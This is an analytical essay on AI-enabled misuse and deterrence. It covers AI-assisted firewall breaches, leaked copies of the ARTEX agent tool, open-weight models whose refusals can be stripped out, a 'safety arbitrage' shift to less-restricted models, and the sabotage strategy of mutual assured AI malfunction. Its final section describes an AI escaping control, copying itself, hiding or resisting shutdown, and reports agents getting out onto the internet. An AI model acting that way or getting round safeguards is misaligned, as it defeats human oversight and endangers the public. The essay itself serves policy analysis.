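A good defence works whichever AI model the attacker uses. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reports that a small group, possibly one person, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. The attackers exploited simple passwords and sign-ins that required only one proof of identity. They wanted money, according to Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*. Requiring a second proof of identity would probably have protected many of those firewalls.

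Anthropic's September cases support the same conclusion. The hackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, and deceptive emails, and none of their operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique.

Some recent AI-driven intrusions took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining high-level access, so a security team that reviews its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop them. The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) advises organisations to cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and let staff review the decision afterwards. It also recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet and replacing permanent machine passwords with ones that expire quickly. CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* reports that organisations are also having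 to install security updates more often, because people are finding flaws faster.

Small organisations have the least money to spend on these measures, and Anthropic expects automation to make attacks worthwhile on targets that were once too small to bother with. Some victims can do almost nothing to protect themselves. Lakana 360 collects data directly from phone networks and flags people who use encryption, so an ordinary Malian may attract attention by trying to protect a conversation.

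### When displacement still leaves less harm

The main objection to all of these measures is that they can move misuse elsewhere instead of stopping it. Chan calls one form of this "safety arbitrage", in which people look for the AI system with the fewest restrictions. Zhipu and the life-science platform both did this. Similarly, a gang that finds one hospital well defended can attack another.

Safeguards on one model lose all their benefit only if everyone they block switches to another model that is equally useful. Suppose 100 people want to use a protected model for an attack, and 20 of them would succeed with it. If the model refuses and all 100 switch to an equally useful one, 20 still succeed. If 30 give up and the other 70 switch to a weaker model that gives each a 10% chance of success, about seven succeed.

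The bird flu researcher ended up with a weaker tool. Some users of booter websites seem to have given up after police seized the sites, since those that returned had far fewer visitors. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, carried on through a new hidden network after the FBI dismantled its old one. Casual offenders are therefore the most likely to stop, while skilled or well-funded ones are the most likely to find an equal substitute.

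If a hospital improves its defences and a gang attacks another hospital instead, the first hospital is safer but the total harm may not change. Total harm falls when enough organisations improve that the remaining targets are scarce or not worth attacking. Governments therefore have a reason to help the weakest organisations, even if each organisation cares only about itself.

Displacement can also help by delaying attackers. If an attacker spends a month rebuilding, defenders have a month to install updates and warn victims, though the delay helps little if they don't use it.

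### ARTEX and the limits of a withdrawal

Copied software makes displacement much easier. ARTEX is a free program that directs a team of AI agents to test a network's security or break into it. It contains no AI model but works with almost any model the user connects. A Chinese developer who publishes as Autumn-27 put it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after hackers began using it. The developer said malicious use went against its purpose.

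Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop its spread. In November, several people were still offering the program for download (Cox, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, 2026). On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state hackers were using modified copies, archived copies and a paid edition. One security company sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Attacks with ARTEX on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information on about 67,000 people.

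In *ARTEX* (2026), Lake counted 1,465 computers visible from the internet that were running the program's control panels in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) found 8,427 panels between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal.

These counts do not measure the number of attackers, because they miss panels hidden behind firewalls, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that some of the visible ones belong to researchers and professional security testers. The program was new and in the news, so use might have grown faster if the developer had left it up. But if the withdrawal had reached most users, thousands of new installations would not have followed.

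The copies are risky for their users too. One package, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. That risk might put off some amateurs, but the backdoor could also give other criminals access to whatever the users had stolen.

The security company ThreatBook ended the free version of a program similar to ARTEX after hackers abused it, but copies remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

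### Open-weight models

A tool like ARTEX still needs a model, so the safeguards on commercial models could in principle stop it. But the FBI found that the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled mostly used Chinese models. The most common were DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and fairly capable and have few visible restrictions. Some of these attackers may be using DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could refuse their requests or ban them. Common rules like those Chan proposes could help in such cases.

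Account bans and identity checks don't apply to an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model, and the attacker can alter the model to remove its tendency to refuse. Defences at the target still work, but they face more attempts. Anthropic's safeguards also do not carry over to a model that another company trains on Claude's answers, a process called distillation.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading commercial ones by about three months on average. A safeguard that keeps a dangerous new ability from malicious actors may therefore work for only about that long, unless open models fall further behind. Defenders can use that time. For example, a software company with early access to a strong model can find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have an equivalent model.

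For ordinary hacking, the delay may offer no protection, because attackers who choose a small, cheap model over the best one available evidently consider it good enough. The delay matters more for tasks that only the strongest models can do, such as giving expert help with a pathogen.

### Which actors each measure reaches

The cases suggest the following pattern, though most cells rest on only a few examples.

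| Measure | State agency | Criminal group | Ideological individual | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Slow it down; it can run its own models | Stop crude requests; cheap substitutes exist | Stop many novices | Protect the newest abilities for a while |
| Bans and shared intelligence | Cost it accounts, which it can replace | Raise costs; many return | Can end a campaign that depends on one service | Disrupt it; large firms have spare accounts |
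| Identity checks | Weak; it can supply genuine papers | Force it to steal or fake identities | Strong, because they expose a real name | Moderate; it can set up a front company |
| Stronger defences | Raise the cost; a patient agency may still get in | Strong, but may send it elsewhere | Strong against someone with few resources | Only protect developers from theft of their models' abilities |

Denial works best against ideological individuals, because most have little money and no organisation to replace what they lose. It would also stop some people whom prison would not deter, including attackers who expect to die. But it is not reliable, since people can use stolen access keys, as the French-speaking hacktivist did.

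State agencies are the hardest to stop. They can pay for their own computers, train specialists and wait for a defender to make a mistake. Denial can still make an operation slower or smaller, which matters if the agency has a deadline or limited staff.

Criminal groups have money and experience, but they need a profit, so doubling the cost of each attack can make some attacks not worth launching. Open models and copied tools push that cost back down, so stopping these groups then depends more on defences at the target.

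Defences are least effective against firms that misuse AI on people who never deal with those firms. For example, a woman whose photograph someone uploads to a nudify site has no system to secure or account to check, and only the site's suppliers can refuse it service.

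## Which measures would still work if AI became far more capable?

People still do part of the work in most AI misuse, even when AI does the larger share. Suppose that AI systems could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous weapon, or run an espionage campaign for months without skilled staff. Which measures still worked would depend mainly on who had those systems, and there are three broad possibilities:

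- A few companies keep the strongest models, and governments watch them closely.
- Anyone can download a comparable model within months.
- One state or firm gains a lead so large that nobody else can resist it.

The present combines the first two scenarios. Developers offer some of their strongest models only to vetted customers, but open-weight models are probably only months behind. The table shows which measures would probably work in each scenario and which would fail.

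| Actor | A few watched companies | Downloadable models | A decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Chip controls and defences slow it down; penalties may deter some theft of models; norms are weak | Chip controls limit its scale; attribution gets harder; defences matter most | Little restrains the leader except its own laws and conscience; other states depend on the leader |
| Criminal group | Access controls hold; arrest remains unlikely in safe havens | Access controls fail; defences and limits on payment hold | Depends on whom the leader lets use its models |
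| Ideological individual | Access controls hold best; arrest during preparation is possible | Access controls fail; norms and penalties deter most but not all; checks on physical materials hold | Access controls hold if the leader restricts its models |
| Firm | Law and reputation hold | Law holds for firms with assets and customers to lose | If a firm leads, only its own government can restrain it, and perhaps not for long |

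### The arithmetic of rare offenders

The number of attackers depends on both how many people could carry out an attack and how many want to. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to make a certain weapon, and one in 1,000 of them would use it if nothing deterred them. Norms and penalties that deter 90% of these ten people leave one attacker. If AI gives a million people the same ability and the same proportion are willing to use it, there are 1,000 potential attackers, and the same measures leave 100.

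| Capable people | Willing to attack | Left if measures deter 90% | Share to deter to leave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 99.9% |

If measures deter 99.9% of 1,000 potential attackers, an average of one still attacks. If these people decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one attacks. To cut that chance to about 10%, the measures would have to deter 99.99% of them.

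A larger share of people may also be willing to attack, because the newcomers might not have a scientist's career to lose. If one in 500 newcomers were willing, measures that deterred 99.9% of those would leave two attackers.

No single measure is likely to stop 99.9% of would-be attackers, but several together might. If penalties and norms deter 90%, access controls block 90% of the rest, and defences defeat 90% of those who remain, one in 1,000 succeeds. This assumes that each measure works as well on people who got past the earlier ones as on would-be attackers in general. But people who ignore the threat of prison are probably more persistent than average. If access controls and defences each stop only 70% of them, nine in 1,000 succeed.

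The danger from undeterred people depends on how much harm each can do. A hundred fraudsters are a routine problem for the police, but one person with a weapon that can kill thousands is a catastrophe. This reasoning barely applies to states, because there are only about 200 and governments can watch the most dangerous ones individually.

### If a few watched companies keep the strongest models

Access controls work best in this scenario because they reduce the number of capable people without having to persuade anyone. If a million people want a dangerous ability and a company gives it only to 10,000 vetted researchers, the first row of the table applies again. The company also sees the requests, so offenders are easier to identify, which makes penalties more credible. Chip controls help preserve this arrangement because training the strongest models takes large numbers of chips, which governments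 can partly count despite smuggling.

The arrangement lasts only as long as the companies keep control of their models' weights. If someone stole and published the weights, the first scenario would become the second.

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda, proposes a US deterrence strategy for AI and treats theft of model weights by foreign states as one of the main things to deter. Its expert ranking placed the strategy first for importance but not among the ten most cost-effective measures. The government would threaten consequences such as economic sanctions, after independent researchers had worked out which responses suit which kinds of attack. Sabotage of data centres, attacks on suppliers and coercion of AI company staff would need different responses from theft. No US government office is currently responsible for extending the country's deterrence policy to AI.

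Because private companies own American AI models, it is unclear how the United States would respond if a foreign state stole one. Washington has made no clear commitment, so a government considering a theft may expect little to happen. American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but proving it in public is harder. Deterrence would therefore require deciding in advance how to respond if the accused state denies responsibility.

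Suppose, as an invented example, that a state values a stolen model at $5 billion, sees a 30% chance of stealing it and expects to spend $100 million on the attempt. Its expected net gain is $1.4 billion. If it sees a 50% chance that Washington would identify it and respond, the response would have to cost it more than $2.8 billion to deter the theft. Better security that cut the chance of success to 5% would reduce that figure to $300 million, and a threat of that size is much easier to believe.

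Recent American policy makes it doubtful that the United States would carry out even the smaller threat. It gave DeepSeek a reprieve, so China could expect similar caution after a theft. *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that a public declaration also has a drawback, because naming AI models as strategic assets tells foreign intelligence services that the models are valuable and may be vulnerable. The proposal aims only to make such attacks rarer and less severe, which is realistic if companies improve their security at the same time.

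### If anyone can download a comparable model

Bans and identity checks would not stop people from misusing downloaded models. Chip controls would still limit states and large firms, which need many chips to train new models or run thousands of copies at once, but would hardly affect one person, who could rent enough computing power to run a single copy.

Attribution would probably become harder too. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, point out that satellites can detect a missile launch and forensic tests can help trace a nuclear weapon, so an attacker could not expect to escape blame. They fear that AI could help create weapons that leave no such traces, including sophisticated cyberattacks and biological agents whose effects appear only after a long delay. AI-generated disinformation could also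 direct suspicion at the wrong country.

Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection, proposes an emergency line between Washington and Beijing, partly in case a terrorist group disguises an attack as the work of one government. The two sides could use the line to compare evidence before retaliating. It would help only if each believed the other's denials, but it would cost very little.

Large numbers of attacks also weaken the threat of punishment. Lee reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. Officials and business leaders in Taiwan mentioned the 2024 figure without alarm. A government cannot respond separately to each attempt, so it responds only to unusual ones, and attackers learn how much they can do without a response.

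Some measures would still work because they do not depend on the model. These include suppliers' checks on dangerous materials, victims' refusal to pay ransoms, and lawsuits against firms with assets. Conscience would also still restrain people, and it may be the main reason most people capable of an attack would never carry one out.

Generous and colleagues admit that nobody has found a satisfactory way to deal with small groups that have very dangerous abilities. They think it is currently impossible to keep such groups from getting the knowledge that AI can give them, partly because no country controls what others release. One option is a modern form of civil defence, such as a distributed system for producing and delivering treatments quickly after a biological attack. But governments have seldom wanted to pay for protection against threats that might never materialise.

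### If one state or firm gains a decisive lead

A state with a decisive lead in AI would have little reason to fear penalties, because no other state could impose them. It could also ignore foreign criticism. The only restraints left in the decision rule would be the effort and resources needed to act, the state's own laws and institutions, and the consciences of the people in charge. A leading firm would still answer to its own government at first, since governments control the courts, the police and the electricity supply. That control might weaken if the government came to depend on the firm's systems for its own security.

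Everyone else's safety from misuse would depend largely on the leader's choices. It could keep its models from criminals and terrorists better than dozens of competing companies do now, but if it were careless or hostile, it could let its allies use them for attacks and surveillance.

Experts disagree about whether such a lead is likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect it to come from "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. The first country to achieve this might move far ahead of a rival only months behind. It could then invent weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. They argue that a country cannot base its security on trusting the leading country to be peaceful.

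In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, Michael Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or programming long before it mastered military strategy, and new discoveries would still need testing and manufacturing. On this view, no single moment gives one country total control, and the larger danger is a series of separate attacks and accidents. Whether or not this view is correct, a state that believes its rival is about to win might attack first.

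### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, because it would feel threatened whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. Each state, expecting this, would hold back from a bid for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

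MAIM works mostly by denial. A state would first spy on its rival and covertly interfere with the training of the rival's model, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the harm, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that it does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even without knowing who would do it.

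MAIM's supporters want governments to make the arrangement safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, holding regular talks, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities. Critics doubt that it meets the basic requirements of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions. It comes from MIRI, an American institute whose founder wants an international halt to frontier AI development. The table compares the main doubts with the replies.

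| Condition | Doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot get the forbidden result without crossing the red line | Progress comes in small steps, and none of them clearly crosses a line | Thousands of AIs doing research without people would be a clear case |
| Rivals can see the crossing | Automated research might succeed before anyone noticed | Most forecasts give it months or years |
| Rivals can explain the line | AI abilities are broad and hard to predict, even for developers | Some ambiguity is useful, and talks can clarify the rest |
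| Rivals can carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably only delay a project | Data centres are hard to hide, and the supply of chips is fragile |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | An open attack risks war | They can start with small steps |
| The threatened loss exceeds the prize | A state might accept delay for a chance of dominance | It would have to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down |
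| The state weighs costs and benefits | Fear and domestic pressure may make leaders reckless | Nuclear deterrence has survived similar strains |

The weakest point of superintelligence deterrence is that states cannot easily see each other's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a new training method can matter as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than American ones. More spying could reveal more, but it could also provoke a crisis because the same spies could steal the technology.

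Poor visibility could lead a country to attack ordinary projects by mistake. As a rough illustration, suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of such years, but also in 10% of the years when nothing unusual is happening. Only about 16% of their alarms would then be genuine, so if every alarm led to an attack, roughly five out of six attacks would hit an ordinary project. Inspections that cut the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the genuine share to about 65%, which is much better but still a poor basis for bombing a nuclear power.

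Sabotage might also fail. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that companies can detect a loss of ability fairly easily by testing the model. They consider state sabotage of AI unlikely at current levels of ability but expect it once AI becomes central to weapons. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons.

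Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and fear of sudden breakthroughs would create these dangers in any race to superintelligence, even without MAIM. They are right that states will spy on and perhaps sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, but that doesn't mean governments should adopt the threat as doctrine. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and a declared policy of attacking first would make each false alarm more dangerous. The strongest part of the proposal is the talks and inspections, which would be valuable with or without the threat.

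### Security against thieves and openness to rivals

MAIM also depends on companies having moderately good security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that projects must be secure enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but exposed enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. A company can hardly aim for exactly that level, because a defence that stops a skilled criminal group will also hinder a state.

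*Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence, but warns that if projects became so secure that cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, states would be left threatening missile strikes. That would be far less stable, because a state would have no options between spying and war.

The two American proposals therefore conflict. The strategy in AI Security Priorities would punish foreign sabotage of American AI, but under MAIM such sabotage must remain possible, and rivals are expected to threaten it. A government could reconcile them by deterring theft and ordinary sabotage while accepting that a reckless bid for superintelligence would invite attack. It would have to explain that exception to its rivals and to companies that had just spent heavily on security.

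MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can see a chip factory more easily than a change in how a company does research. An earlier line would delay useful AI, and the estimates of chip smuggling show that even hardware counts miss many chips.

Others would rely on resilience, the ability to absorb an attack or a rival's breakthrough. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep roughly level with each other, and harden their infrastructure. Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), would likewise have the United States avoid disaster whatever the pace of progress, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience works in all three scenarios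 and against all four kinds of actor, except that it would fail in the third scenario if the leader's advantage really were overwhelming.

### Are nuclear and biological weapons good precedents?

The best precedent for restraint by a dominant power is that the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because American leaders held back even against opponents without nuclear weapons, including in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In her account, the anti-nuclear movement and countries without the weapons spent decades building a taboo against their use, often despite resistance from American officials.

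If she is right, a norm can restrain a state that nobody can punish, which is what the third scenario would need. But American leaders also worried about provoking Moscow, losing allies and setting an example for others, and those worries could also explain their restraint. Survey experiments by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would approve of a nuclear strike if it worked much better than a conventional one. The taboo may therefore depend more on a small number of officials than on the public's moral views.

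The nuclear taboo had two advantages that AI norms lack. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear explosion has occurred, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what one does. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford cites this clear red line as part of why nuclear deterrence works. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers could identify an equivalent threshold on the way to superintelligence. A taboo is more plausible for one recognisable act, such as releasing an AI-designed pathogen, than for a level of AI capability or for everyday misuse.

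Biological weapons are the more discouraging case. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes presented as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

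The norm against biological weapons led Moscow to hide its program but not to stop it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and many Soviet officials believed the United States was cheating too. An attempt to add verification collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Still, most countries never built such weapons, and the ban has some value because even its worst violator felt obliged to hide.

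Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the Brookings collection, fears that AI will be as hard to check as biological weapons, because laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites of a nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres where companies train the strongest models are easier to check, because they are so big and hot that satellites can find them and builders can hardly put them underground. They can both be right, because they describe different activities. An agreement to limit the training of the largest models could borrow from nuclear inspections, at least while training needs such buildings. An agreement not to misuse a finished model would be hard to check, as the biological treaty was, since a state could break it in an ordinary office.

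### An AI that nobody controls

Threats might have no effect on an AI system that had escaped human control. Generous and colleagues argue that a highly capable AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power is unlikely to share the incentives that make people respond to threats. Sanctions and prison would not deter it, and even physical force might fail if it had copies elsewhere. An AI that wanted to keep running might respond to a threat of shutdown, but it would also have a reason to hide or resist.

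OpenAI's agents have already given some warning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that the agents began getting out onto the internet in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

Loss of control needs different remedies from misuse, because there is no offender whose decision a penalty or norm could change. Developers need better ways to train, monitor and contain AI systems, and the ability to shut them down. Experts at Los Alamos suggest studying such systems on isolated machines and preparing emergency teams.

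Misuse and loss of control overlap when people's choices lead to an uncontrolled AI. Someone who deliberately releases such a system to cause harm is misusing it, and the law can threaten that person with punishment beforehand, even if nothing can threaten the system afterwards. Reckless developers do not intend harm, but they have money, licences and freedom to lose, so fines and liability can still influence how carefully they work.
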